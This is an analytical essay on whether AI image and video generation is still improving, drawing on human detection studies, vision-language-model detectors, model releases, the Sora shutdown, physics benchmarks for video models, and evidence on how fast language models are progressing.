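Fatih Porikli of Qualcomm argued in an August 2026 interview with TWIML AI that realistic images can still be incorrect, and that bigger models alone won't fix this. Porikli proposes training objectives that give users more control, and separating the planning of a scene from the drawing. One of the Qualcomm team's methods, Ar2Can, divides the work of generating pictures of several people between an "architect" and an "artist". The interview also covers reinforcement learning and agents that manage the whole process.

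Qualcomm sponsored the episode and has a commercial reason to favour this view, because it makes chips for phones, which can't run the largest models. But the evidence from other teams mostly supports Porikli. On GenOlympiad, the much larger FLUX.2 dev did no better than FLUX.1 dev, while planning and checking have raised scores on precise prompts without any change to the image model. Planning helps less with errors in the drawing itself, such as in hands and other anatomy, and fixing those may still require a larger or better-trained image model.

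## Is quality near its ceiling, with only speed, price and editing left to improve?

A common argument for the ceiling view is that a generated picture can't look more real than a photograph, so realism can't improve once people can no longer tell the two apart. Developers can then only improve speed, price and editing, which is mostly what they advertised in late 2026. People struggle to tell the best models' pictures of ordinary objects from photographs, although they did much better with portraits made in 2025. But a picture that passes for a photograph can still show the wrong thing, and people have kept preferring newer models to older ones whose pictures already looked real.

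### Why one test found 54% and another 85%

Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to tell real photographs of men and women from AI-generated ones. Over 233 sessions of 20 pictures each, they were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing. The photographs came from a public collection of captioned web images, and Midjourney v7 generated the other pictures from the same captions, such as a man walking through an airport with high ceilings.

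*Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports a very different result. In that study, 1,664 adults saw real portraits and versions of the same portraits that ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 had generated in July 2025. They saw one picture at a time and correctly judged whether it was real or AI-generated 85% of the time. *Frontier vision–language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) later reanalysed the data by generator. Participants recognised 80.4% of ChatGPT-4o's portraits and 88.9% of Imagen 3's as AI-generated.

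Differences between the participants probably explain little of this gap. Both experiments recruited largely through social media and word of mouth. Accuracy in the portrait study fell from 88.5% among people in their twenties to 65.9% among those in their sixties, but even the oldest group did much better than Pavão's average. Pavão also didn't have a much newer generator, since Midjourney v7 and ChatGPT-4o's image generator both came out in spring 2025.

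The choice of pictures probably matters more. Pavão ran each prompt several times and kept the most realistic results, because many of the others looked artificial. Suppose one in four of a model's pictures looks entirely real, so that people can only guess, and people recognise the rest 95% of the time. They would catch 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 95% = 84% of the model's pictures. If someone made eight versions of each picture and kept the best, 90% of the pictures kept would look entirely real, and people would catch only about half of those. The same model could therefore produce something close to both results.

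Pavão defends the selection by arguing that people who post generated pictures also choose the best ones. That is a good reason to use such a test to estimate how often people will be fooled online, but the test is a poor way to find out whether a model can still improve in fidelity, because the faults are in the rejected pictures.

The task was also easier in the portrait study. Participants practised on four pictures and learned the answers before they started. The study's pictures were close-ups of faces, which show a lot of skin, whereas some of Midjourney's scenes would have shown much less. People who said they had looked at texture were nearly 4 percentage points more accurate than others of the same age and sex who used the same kind of device. Texture was the only one of the nine visual clues on the checklist that clearly helped in the reanalysis.

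### Newer models without hand-picking

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, avoided the selection problem and compared more generators. They collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in small legal disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. GPT-4o described each photograph, including flaws such as bad lighting, and six image models each generated one picture from the description. The researchers replaced a picture only if generation failed. Each of 136 participants then judged ten real photographs and ten generated pictures.

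Participants were right 64.8% of the time overall, but their accuracy depended heavily on the generator. They caught 93.0% of the pictures by Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Plus and only 48.5% of those by Nano Banana Pro. Even with Nano Banana Pro they did slightly better than guessing, because they called only 35.8% of the real photographs fake. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% as indistinguishable from chance, but it should be compared with about 35.8%, the share of Nano Banana Pro's pictures that participants would have called fake if they had seen no difference.

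A standard measure called sensitivity, or $d'$, takes both kinds of answer into account:

$$d'=z(H)-z(F)$$

Here $H$ is the share of generated pictures that people correctly call fake, and $F$ is the share of real photographs that they wrongly call fake. The function $z$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who can't see any difference has a sensitivity of 0. For Nano Banana Pro, $z(0.485)$ is −0.04 and $z(0.358)$ is −0.36, which gives a sensitivity of about 0.3. The table shows sensitivities calculated from the combined answers in the three experiments.

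| Experiment | Generator | Generated pictures caught | Real photographs called fake | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and Kim, portraits | Imagen 3 | 88.9% | 14.3% | 2.3 |
| Kim and Kim, portraits | ChatGPT-4o | 80.4% | 14.3% | 1.9 |
| Tan and colleagues, evidence | Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 35.8% | 1.8 |
| Tan and colleagues, evidence | Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 35.8% | 1.3 |
| Tan and colleagues, evidence | Nano Banana | 62.4% | 35.8% | 0.7 |
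| Tan and colleagues, evidence | GPT Image 1.5 | 52.5% | 35.8% | 0.4 |
| Tan and colleagues, evidence | FLUX.2 [max] | 51.0% | 35.8% | 0.4 |
| Tan and colleagues, evidence | Nano Banana Pro | 48.5% | 35.8% | 0.3 |
| Pavão, people | Midjourney v7, hand-picked | 51.8% | 44.2% | 0.2 |

Fidelity seems to have still been improving in late 2025, since people recognized a far smaller share of pictures as AI-generated when they came from Google's Nano Banana Pro than when they came from Nano Banana, which was only three months older. That share can't fall much further, at least for this sort of picture. None of the three experiments includes a generator from 2026, so the newest models may have closed the remaining gap.

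But a dented car in a badly lit phone photograph is fairly easy to imitate. Tan and colleagues deliberately left out well-lit professional photographs, and blur can hide mistakes that would be obvious in a sharp picture. They also showed the pictures at no more than 450 pixels high and didn't let people zoom in. The portrait study had a similar limit. FLUX 3.1, a model from December 2026, can make 16-megapixel pictures, which have about 80 times as many pixels as a 450-pixel square. People in these tests could not have seen mistakes that are visible only at full size.

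More time doesn't always help. Pavão's participants spent about 7 seconds on a picture, and those who took longer did better. In the legal study, however, people were right on 72% of their fastest answers, which took about 12 seconds, and only 61% of their slowest, which took about two minutes. Perhaps a few more seconds are enough to find any obvious clue, and people still looking after a minute have a picture without one.

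Participants called 35.8% of the real photographs fake, and 51% of the real receipts. This also shows a problem with using such tests to measure realism. As people come to expect generated pictures, they may trust photographs less, and their accuracy can fall even if the models don't improve.

### How vision-language models compare

Models that can read pictures may detect differences that people miss. Kim and colleagues showed 19 vision-language models four labelled examples, then tested them on nearly all the portraits from the human study. Real and generated pictures counted equally towards each model's score. The best of the 14 models tested in June 2026 scored 87.1%, about the same as adults in their twenties and thirties. Four weeks later, the researchers tested five newer models, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%.

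Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identified all 132 generated portraits but also called 22.7% of the real photographs fake. Its sensitivity was 3.4, compared with about 2.4 for people in their twenties. GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to call a picture fake and missed about 13% of the generated ones. People in the study had no strong bias toward either answer. The weakest model, Llama 4 Maverick, scored 58.3% because it labelled nearly every picture real.

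These results show that the portraits from July 2025 still contained visible signs that they were generated, including signs that many people missed. The models may have had an unfair advantage, though. Some of the newer ones may have seen these images in training, because the real photographs come from a well-known public collection and the generated ones had been online since August 2025, with file names or folders that revealed the answers. The scores were also unstable. When the researchers changed the labelled examples, about a quarter of the models' answers changed at least once, though some of this was normal variation between runs.

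The models did far worse on the legal photographs. Tan and colleagues tested four, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of Nano Banana Pro's pictures. People caught far more but also rejected many real photographs.

Both research teams tested Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B. It scored 87.1% on the portraits but detected only 1% of Nano Banana Pro's pictures and 1.5% of GPT Image 1.5's. The gap is probably due partly to the newer generators and partly to the setup, because Tan and colleagues gave the models no labelled examples. A model that hasn't seen such examples may need very strong evidence before it classifies a picture as generated. The researchers didn't run the July 2026 models on these pictures, so it isn't known whether a model with better vision would find signs that they were generated.

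A developer could in principle remove faults that people no longer notice by using a good detector to evaluate outputs during training. The detectors' explanations would be less useful. In the portrait study, about half of the models' explanations mentioned skin that was too smooth, but the same phrase appeared when the models wrongly rejected real photographs, so it mostly indicated which answer the model had given.

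### Realism isn't the only thing people can see

If people can't tell a model's pictures from photographs, the model can't gain much by making its pictures more realistic, at least on the subjects tested. People may still be able to tell a better picture from a worse one.

In the legal study, people identified only 52.5% of GPT Image 1.5's pictures as AI-generated, not much more than the share of real photographs they mistook for AI-generated ones. Yet on Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, GPT Image 2.5 would beat it in about 63% of blind votes, so voters evidently still saw differences they cared about. The two tests use different prompts, and the leaderboard also includes illustrations and designs, which aren't meant to look like photographs. But most users want illustrations or designs at least some of the time, so improving them also improves quality.

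Experiments on realism also use scenes that models already draw well. Each scene comes from a real photograph and usually has one main subject. Participants judge only whether the picture is a photograph, so they never learn if it shows five boys when the caption specified four. A model could therefore score perfectly on realism and still make the kinds of errors found on GenOlympiad, where the best image model gets fewer than one task in four entirely right, although scores have been rising.

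Music is further evidence that the two questions differ. Listeners preferred some generated clips to human-made ones, but they could still tell from the voice that certain songs were generated.

The perceptual argument holds for customers with simple needs. A shop that needs a plain picture of a mug on a table may already find the fidelity good enough, and will choose its next model by price. There are probably a great many such customers. The argument is weaker for an illustrator with a complicated brief.

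### What Images 2.6 and FLUX 3.1 improved

Two releases from late 2026 look like good evidence for the ceiling view. OpenAI released Images 2.6 on November 4, and Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3.1 Image a month later. Black Forest Labs' *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) calls it the fastest frontier image model. The model makes a one-megapixel picture in about 3 seconds, for 1.5 cents in its fast mode or 3 cents in its quality mode.

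The table separates tangential gains from core ones, which extend what the model can depict or compose correctly.

| Claimed gain | Release | Kind of gain |
|---|---|---|
| 50% faster generation | Images 2.6 | Tangential |
| Short animations | Images 2.6 | A new format, but partly core if the subject has to stay the same as it moves |
| Characters and products that stay the same through edits | Images 2.6 | Partly core |
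| One-megapixel pictures in about 3 seconds, from 1.5 cents | FLUX 3.1 | Tangential |
| Pictures of up to 16 megapixels | FLUX 3.1 | Tangential |
| Edits confined to a marked area | FLUX 3.1 | Mostly tangential |
| Exact colour codes, and boxes that show where an object should go | FLUX 3.1 | Mostly tangential |
| Consistent use of several reference pictures | FLUX 3.1 | Partly core |
| 14 places higher than FLUX 3 in third-party rankings | FLUX 3.1 | Could be either |

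Arena's blind votes on art prompts fit this reading, since Images 2.6 at its medium setting scored almost the same as Images 2.5.

The evidence from FLUX 3.1 is less clear. Black Forest Labs says that the model also scores above Google's Nano Banana 2.1, which would be a real gain in quality for such a fast model. But the company reports the improvement as places gained on the leaderboard, and a modest gain in score can move a model up several places when scores are close. In late November, the top five models on Arena's art leaderboard were within 47 points of each other. Even a large gain in votes could come from a more attractive style.

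The last two announcements are a poor guide to 2026 as a whole. Both are minor updates, as their version numbers suggest, and earlier releases that year made much larger claims about what the models could do. ChatGPT Images 2.0, from April, could reason about a request before drawing. In July, Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3* (2026) described training one model on images, video and audio together. The company argues that a model trained on all three should learn more about how objects behave, because each kind of data leaves something out. A photograph shows where a ball is, a video shows how it falls, and the sound of the impact gives a clue to what it's made of.

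That is a case for core progress, but so far it rests mainly on reasoning. The announcement of FLUX 3.1 five months later contains little about physical scenes, and a test of mirrors, water and stacked objects would be needed to show whether the joint training helped with them.

Announcements are also an unreliable guide to what has improved. Most of what OpenAI advertised in Images 2.5 was tangential to quality, yet the model scored higher than its predecessor on GenOlympiad. A company may advertise speed first because any customer can notice it, whereas a gain of a few percentage points on prompts with ten requirements is much harder to show in an advertisement.

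### Where editing and cheapness become something more

Editing is the hardest of these gains to classify, because some edits need an understanding of the scene and others need hardly any. FLUX 3.1 lets a user brush over part of a picture and describe a change, and it leaves everything outside the brushed area as it was. One of the company's examples turns a single seat in a blue auditorium yellow. A program can guarantee that the other seats don't change by copying their pixels from the original, so keeping them intact doesn't prove that the model has any understanding of the scene. The model still has to generate a yellow seat with plausible folds and shadows.

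The guarantee can make a picture wrong. If there were a mirror behind the seat and the user had brushed over only the seat, the reflection would have to stay blue. A model that kept track of the scene would change the reflection too, if the guarantee allowed it.

When the user doesn't mark the area to edit, the model also has to work out which pixels to change. In another of Black Forest Labs' examples, the user asks for a different colour on the houses in the background, and the model recolours the walls but leaves the branches and berries in front of them unchanged. A third example adds an inflatable flamingo to a swimming pool and then two sun loungers to the lawn, and each new object has to fit the perspective and light of the original. The company chose these examples, so they show that such edits are possible but not how often they succeed.

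Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026) reports that Images 2.5 preserved the likeness of people and pets much better than its predecessor in early testing. If a user uploads a photograph of a dog from the left and asks to see it from the front, the model has to invent the half of the face that the photograph doesn't show and make it fit the half that it does. Companies announce this as editing, but it is also a new ability to depict a particular subject. A fair test would use several photographs of the same dog and keep one back to compare with the result.

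Small errors also add up over a series of edits, as they do in long prompts. If a model keeps a face recognisable in 95% of single edits, and mistakes are independent, the face will still be recognisable after ten edits about 60% of the time. For a model that succeeds in 99% of single edits, the figure is about 90%. The two models would look almost the same on a test with only one edit, but a designer making many edits would probably give up on the first model halfway through a job and be able to finish the same job with the second.

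Lower prices can also improve quality, because they allow more attempts at a picture. In FLUX 3.1's fast mode, 32 pictures cost 48 cents. In Mun and colleagues' tests, extra attempts alone helped only a little, but their system of checking and correcting did much better with an average of about 14 attempts. At the fast-mode price, 14 attempts would cost 21 cents, plus the cost of checking.

So cheaper images make some hard requests practical, but only when combined with a good checker. Someone who judges the image model only by its first try will still consider the gain tangential.

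### Cost and demand

Companies would have good reasons to work on speed and price even if quality were improving as fast as ever. At FLUX 3.1's lower price, the 4 billion pictures that OpenAI's users make each week would cost $60 million. OpenAI's own costs are surely different, but at anything like that scale, halving the computing needed for each picture would save a lot of money.

A lack of money or interest could still slow progress before any technical limit does. At least one large developer has cut back on generated media for such reasons. On March 24, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was shutting down Sora, an app that let people make and share short AI-generated videos and had gone viral the previous autumn (AP, 2026). The company told reporters it was doing this "as we focus and compute demand grows", according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*.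 Sora's researchers were to keep working on simulations of the physical world for robotics.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, the Sora app cost about $1 million a day. Its user count reached about a million, then fell to about 500,000 and never recovered. At that level, the app cost roughly $2 a day per user, or $60 a month, three times the price of a basic ChatGPT subscription. OpenAI also cancelled training runs for new video models.

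Demand for computing power elsewhere seems to have mattered as much as the loss of users. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, says OpenAI reportedly moved Sora's computing power to a new model for coding and business products. The Sora team had proposed another video model for use inside ChatGPT, but the company decided training it would cost too much.

Other companies' video apps were still attracting users. Bloomberg's *The AI Video Apps Gaining Ground After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown* (2026) reported that Kling, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, had 7.8 million monthly users in March, compared with 4.7 million for Sora. (Monthly figures are higher than the daily ones because many people open an app only occasionally.) By October, OpenAI was planning to bring Sora back, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora*. The article also reported that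 xAI and Google had continued working on video.

The episode is poor evidence that generated media had stopped improving. OpenAI gave up on a product that cost too much for the number of people who used it, when it had more profitable uses for the same chips. But the episode shows how progress could slow for commercial reasons, which scaling laws don't cover. A company that can earn more from a coding model than from a better video model may not train the video model.

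Still pictures are less exposed to this risk, because they need far less computing than video and people make billions of them. Image generation also benefits from language models that companies are improving anyway. The greater danger to image quality is that most customers will be satisfied with it. If they can't see the difference between this year's portraits and next year's, developers will have little reason to pay for the improvement.

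OpenAI's pricing in April suggests that it expected some people to pay for more than realism. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reports that all ChatGPT users, including free users, got Images 2.0's sharper editing and better text. Only subscribers, who pay $20 a month or more, got the mode that searches the web and checks its own output. That mode presumably costs more to run, so the price doesn't prove that demand for it is strong.

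## How far do the gains carry over to video and to AI in general?

Video is the nearest test of whether the gains in pictures carry over, because developers build video generators in almost the same way as image generators. *HunyuanVideo* describes a flow-matching network that treats a picture as a video with a single frame. Its autoencoder packs every four frames after the first into one slice, so a clip of 129 frames, about five seconds, becomes 33 slices and has 33 times as many tokens as one picture of the same size. Video has improved visibly since 2024, but the models still get a lot of physics wrong. Progress in pictures and music is much weaker evidence about AI in general, because language models have their own record, which looks different.

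### From Sora to the leaders of late 2026

OpenAI presented Sora in February 2024. It could make silent clips of up to a minute from a written prompt, when most other models were limited to a few seconds. Google announced Veo 2 that December and Veo 3 the following May. Veo 3 also generated speech and sound effects to match the picture. OpenAI's Sora 2 added sound in September 2025.

Releases in 2026 mostly made videos longer and easier to direct. ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 generates several shots, with the cuts between them, in one pass. DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* says this helps characters look the same from shot to shot. In May, Google introduced Gemini Omni Flash, which accepts any mix of text, images, audio and video (The Next Web, *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model*, 2026). Seedance 2.5 followed in July. ByteDance Seed's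 *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026) says the model generates 30 seconds at a time and accepts up to 50 pictures, clips and recordings as references.

Genie 3, which Google DeepMind presented in August 2025, generates interactive video. The user describes a place and then moves through it while the model generates 24 frames a second, each based on the earlier frames and the user's latest move. Google said these places stayed consistent for a few minutes. Researchers call this kind of system a world model, meaning one that predicts how a scene will change, ideally also in response to actions.

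Video models' ratings in blind votes jumped early in 2026 and have changed little since. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-I2V v1.1* leaderboard compares models on animating a given picture and adding sound. Google's Veo 3.1, listed there as a January model, has an Elo rating of 1,028. Seedance 2.0, from March, has 1,121, enough to win 63% of votes between the two. The highest-rated model, MiniMax H3 from July, has 1,140. It would win 53% of votes against Seedance 2.0, and their margins of error overlap. The top models, from five companies, are within 13 points of each other. FLUX 3 Max, at $2.55 per minute of video, has the same rating as Seedance 2.5, at $34.12.

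A few quiet months don't prove that video has reached a plateau. Image ratings stalled in 2024, then jumped in 2025. Votes that compare single clips may also miss some changes. In mid-November, IT之家 listed Seedance 2.0 sixth on Arena's video leaderboard and the newer 2.5 seventh, although 2.5 can do several things that 2.0 can't.

AI video still has many faults that users can complain about. *想做AI视频，不知道用哪款模型？我们帮你测完了* (DoNews, 2026) lists faces that change between shots, noodles that twirl unconvincingly around chopsticks and shop signs full of garbled Chinese characters. It also reports that Kling, the Chinese video company, had just raised about 19.8 billion yuan at a valuation of roughly $18 billion, so investors were evidently still willing to fund AI video even though OpenAI had left it.

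### Do video models learn the laws of motion?

A model could make a ball fall correctly because it has learned how things fall, or because it has copied a similar video. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, tried to tell these apart with simulated videos, for which they knew the right answer exactly. In the simplest, a ball crosses the screen at constant speed. The model gets the first three frames and generates the rest, and a program then finds the ball in each frame and works out its velocity. The error is

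$$e=\frac{1}{N\,|T|}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t\in T}\big|v^i_t-\hat v^i_t\big|$$

where $N$ is the number of balls, $|T|$ the number of usable frames, $v$ the velocity in the generated video and $\hat v$ the true one. So $e$ is simply how far off the velocity is on average.

Kang and colleagues trained models of 22 million to 310 million parameters on 30,000 to 3 million simulated videos. When objects' speeds and sizes were within the range of the training videos, the largest model had an error of 0.012. The simulator's own videos have an error of 0.010 by the same measure, so the model was almost perfect. Outside that range, its error was 0.427, about 36 times as large. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model had an error of 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million, and a larger model did no better.

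The mistakes looked like copying from the training videos. After the researchers added mirrored videos of fast balls, a slow ball could suddenly reverse direction. A model trained on red balls and blue squares could turn a red square into a ball, because it matched objects by colour rather than shape.

The models did much better with new combinations of familiar objects. In a second experiment, each video showed a red ball and four of eight other kinds of object falling and colliding. The researchers kept ten of the 70 possible combinations for testing. People judged 67% of the generated test videos physically implausible when the training videos covered only six combinations, but only 10% when they covered 60. The number of training videos also grew tenfold, from 600,000 to 6 million.

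Kang and colleagues conclude that scaling alone won't teach video models fundamental physical laws. Their results are more encouraging for ordinary video making. More varied data helped a great deal with new combinations of familiar things, and most unusual requests to a commercial model will be of this kind, because it trains on footage of balls moving at nearly every speed. Failure outside the training range matters more for a robot, or for anyone who wants to simulate something that nobody has filmed.

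### Physics-IQ and its newest scores

Commercial models need a test with real footage. A prompt such as "an apple falls from a tree" isn't enough. As *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out, the model may make the apple fall only because the prompt said so. To avoid this, Motamed, Culp and colleagues wrote prompts that describe the scene without revealing what happens next in *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025). Their benchmark, Physics-IQ, has 66 experiments, such as a row of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle. They filmed each one twice from three angles, for a total of 396 eight-second videos. Models get either the first three seconds or just the final frame of those three seconds, and have to generate the remaining five.

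A program then compares the generated video with the real one. One of its four measures marks every part of the picture where something moved and divides the overlap by the combined area:

$$\text{overlap score}=\frac{|M_{\text{real}}\cap M_{\text{generated}}|}{|M_{\text{real}}\cup M_{\text{generated}}|}$$

If a real ball and a generated ball each pass over 100 squares of a grid and 50 of those squares are the same, the score is 50/150, or 0.33, because the two balls cover 150 different squares in total. Two real takes of the same experiment average only 0.678, so Motamed and colleagues count that as a perfect score, which gives the generated ball about 49%. The other measures cover when and how much things move, and how closely the colours match.

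The best of the eight model set-ups that Motamed and colleagues tested on physics in January 2025, Google's VideoPoet, scored 29.5 out of 100. Sora came last with 10.0, although its videos looked the most real. When Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick the generated video from a pair, it was right only 55.6% of the time with Sora. A video can therefore look real and still get the physics wrong. In another model's continuation, a burning match touches water, and a candle appears from nowhere and catches fire from the match. Motamed and colleagues found no correlation between realism and physics scores across models, but this is weak evidence, because with only eight cases they could have missed even a fairly strong correlation. Sora also lost points for cutting to a new shot or moving the camera, which has little to do with physics.

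*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) corrected several such problems. It rewrote unclear prompts, removed movements unrelated to the experiment, and gave every video equal weight. One original prompt described a tennis ball rolling towards a rubber duck but gave no hint of its speed, so a model could reasonably show it stopping halfway. The new prompt specifies that the ball hits the duck. The table shows both versions of the test. The first three rows come from Motamed and colleagues.

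| Model | Original test | Corrected test |
|---|---|---|
| VideoPoet, given three seconds of video | 29.5 | – |
| Runway Gen 3 | 22.8 | – |
| Sora | 10.0 | – |
| Sora 2, October 2025 | 42.8 | – |
| Sora 2, April 2026 | 12.7 | 26.5 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |

On the original test, the best score for a model that starts from a single picture rose from 22.8 in January 2025 to 35.4 in spring 2026. That is real progress, but slow compared with the change in how the videos look. Sora 2 scored 42.8 in a single run in October 2025, then only 12.7 with the same prompts in April. Rädsch and colleagues don't explain the drop. OpenAI may have changed the version it offered. Camera movement was also part of the problem, since prompts that firmly fixed the camera in place doubled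 the April score.

These models probably can't score 100, because a still picture doesn't show how fast a ball is rolling. VideoPoet scored only 20.3 when it got one frame instead of three seconds of video. The 2026 test leaves out Seedance 2.5, Gemini Omni and the other leaders of late 2026, so it can't show whether the newest models have done better. *PhyWorldBench* (Gu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still describes accurate physics as an unresolved challenge for video models.

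### Tasks that nobody trained them for

Other experiments make video models look more capable. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tried Veo 3 twelve times on each of 62 kinds of task, giving it a picture and an instruction, and measured its performance on seven tasks more carefully. Its developers had not trained it specifically for these tasks, which included outlining objects, mixing colours and solving mazes. To solve a maze, it had to generate a video of a red dot sliding along the path to the exit.

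Veo 3 solved 78% of the 5-by-5 mazes when given ten tries at each, compared with 14% for Veo 2, which Google had announced only five months earlier. If all the mazes were equally hard, 78% in ten tries would mean about 14% on a single try. Some were surely easier than others, so the single-try figure is probably higher, but the model is far from reliable. Veo 3 scored 0.77 at tracing edges, compared with 0.90 for the best specialised program.

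Changing the wording of the prompt changed the results a lot. On a task of completing symmetrical patterns, the best and worst prompts differed by 40 percentage points for familiar shapes and 64 for random ones. Google's system also used a language model to rewrite each prompt, and that model probably solved the Sudoku puzzle. But Wiedemer and colleagues at Google DeepMind checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture. Google's image model, Nano Banana, did as well as Veo 3 or better on rectangular mazes, so making a video isn't always an advantage. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) was more sceptical, finding that the models did better on short, local movements than on long chains of cause and effect.

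In November 2026, some of the same researchers tested whether video models can also learn from examples in the prompt. Hochlehnert, Wiedemer and colleagues (2026), in *Video models are in-context learners*, invented a colour change that was unlikely to be in any training data:

$$r'=255-b,\qquad g'=g,\qquad b'=(r+128)\bmod 256$$

In one test, Gemini Omni 1.1 had to apply a color rule to a picture. The rule changes a pixel with red 200, green 50 and blue 100 to red 155, green 50 and blue 72. When the model got only a written description of the rule, its error was about as large as if it had left the picture unchanged. One worked example reduced the error in 31 of 32 prompt arrangements, and four examples reduced it further than one did in 28 of the 32.

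Examples also helped Omni and Seedance 2.5 with most practical tasks, such as marking a person's joints or estimating how far away things are. The gains were less consistent for reasoning. On a set of 50 visual puzzles, five examples lowered the error only slightly, and the difference could be chance. Extra examples sometimes made the results worse because the model mixed pieces of them into its answer. Both models still perform worse than specialised programs.

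### LeCun's objection to predicting pixels

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued soon after Sora's announcement that generating pixels was a wasteful way to learn how the world works and would fail. Predicting where a car is going doesn't require predicting how each leaf on the roadside trees will move, but a model that has to generate the leaves spends much of its capacity on them. LeCun also pointed out that a scene can continue in a huge number of plausible ways, and a video generator only has to produce one of them to look good. A robot, by contrast, has to predict how the results of its possible actions would differ.

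LeCun's alternative is to predict a summary of the video instead of the video itself. *A Survey* (2025), a review of research on robots and world models, describes this approach, called V-JEPA. One network turns the video into lists of numbers, and another predicts the numbers for hidden parts of the video. The lists don't need enough detail to redraw the scene, so the model can leave out things like leaves. Meta's V-JEPA 2, from 2025, learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot footage, it could plan simple movements for a robot arm.

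Experiments on still images by Henighan and colleagues give the argument about waste some support. Knowing the caption changed the loss by only about 0.1%, so training puts little direct pressure on a model to get the scene right. But a model can still learn a lot from a small share of the loss. Motamed and colleagues note that language models learn grammar by predicting text alone, and argue that better physics should make the next frame easier to predict. Modern video generators also work on compressed latents, which already leave out some fine detail, and they generate one possible future instead of a blurry average of them all.

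Veo 3's results on mazes are hard to reconcile with the claim that the method would fail altogether. LeCun may still be right that it is inefficient, and nobody has compared the two approaches with equal data and computing power on a wide range of tasks. Developers can also combine the approaches. Rädsch and colleagues list research that uses V-JEPA 2 to score videos generated by a pixel-based model. Those scores can then be used to train the model or to select its most plausible video.

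A separate objection is that a model may not be able to learn cause and effect just by watching, however it makes its predictions. A child finds out what makes a tower fall by pushing it, whereas a video model only watches. *World Models* (2026), another review, treats whether watching is enough as perhaps the most important open question in the field. A great deal of video shows people pushing, pouring and dropping things, so the difference is smaller than it sounds, but video doesn't record how hard someone pushed. World models that train on actions as well as footage could supply some of the missing information.

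### The argument from pictures to everything else

Someone who has watched Imagen's failed horses turn into ChatGPT's pictures may reasonably expect the rest of AI to improve as fast. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Image, audio and language models use much the same kind of network, the same chips and similar training methods.
2. Image and audio models have improved quickly since 2022.
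3. Fields that share these things improve at similar rates.
4. So AI in general will keep improving quickly.

The first two steps are sound. HunyuanVideo uses a language model to process its prompts and borrows techniques that make language models faster. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presents its video generator as part of the Gemini family. A cheaper chip or a better training method can therefore help several fields.

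The third step is weak, because a field's progress also depends on its data, on how developers can tell good results from bad ones, and on how many mistakes users will accept. This is true even within generated media. Video uses almost the same methods as still pictures, but its physics scores have improved much more slowly than its visual quality. An illustrator can throw away nine pictures out of ten, but a company can't use a program that gets its accounts wrong nine times out of ten.

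The timing doesn't fit well either. Language models made a major advance in late 2024 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Image ratings hardly rose that year. They jumped in 2025, after OpenAI and Google built image generation into their language models, and much of the later improvement in difficult pictures came from having a language model plan them. Progress in language models seems to have helped image generation more than the reverse, so anyone interested in language models can look at them directly.

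Hochlehnert and colleagues ask whether generative models of every kind follow a common path. OpenAI's GPT-1 needed extra training for each task, GPT-2 could attempt some tasks from an instruction alone, and GPT-3 learned from examples in the prompt. Video models have now gone through the same stages. If the path is common to all generative models, reasoning may come next for video. But language models learned to reason largely by practising on problems with answers that a computer could check, and it isn't obvious how much of video can be checked that way.

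### Faster progress where a computer can check the answer

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the best evidence that progress differs between fields. It examines four measures of language models: an index combining many benchmarks, an index of mathematics tests, the length of task that a model can complete half the time, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. For each measure, it fits several kinds of curve to the earlier results and checks which best predicts the later ones.

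Progress had sped up on three of the four. Two straight lines usually fitted the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. On the fourth, WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, perhaps because developers haven't trained models for its format, which allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

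Epoch AI warns that the measures that show acceleration mostly cover mathematics and programming. Computers can check answers in these fields, so a model can attempt millions of problems and be trained on its correct answers. Progress in other abilities may not have accelerated at all. None of the four measures covers images or sound, so the analysis neither supports nor contradicts the case for continued progress in generated media.

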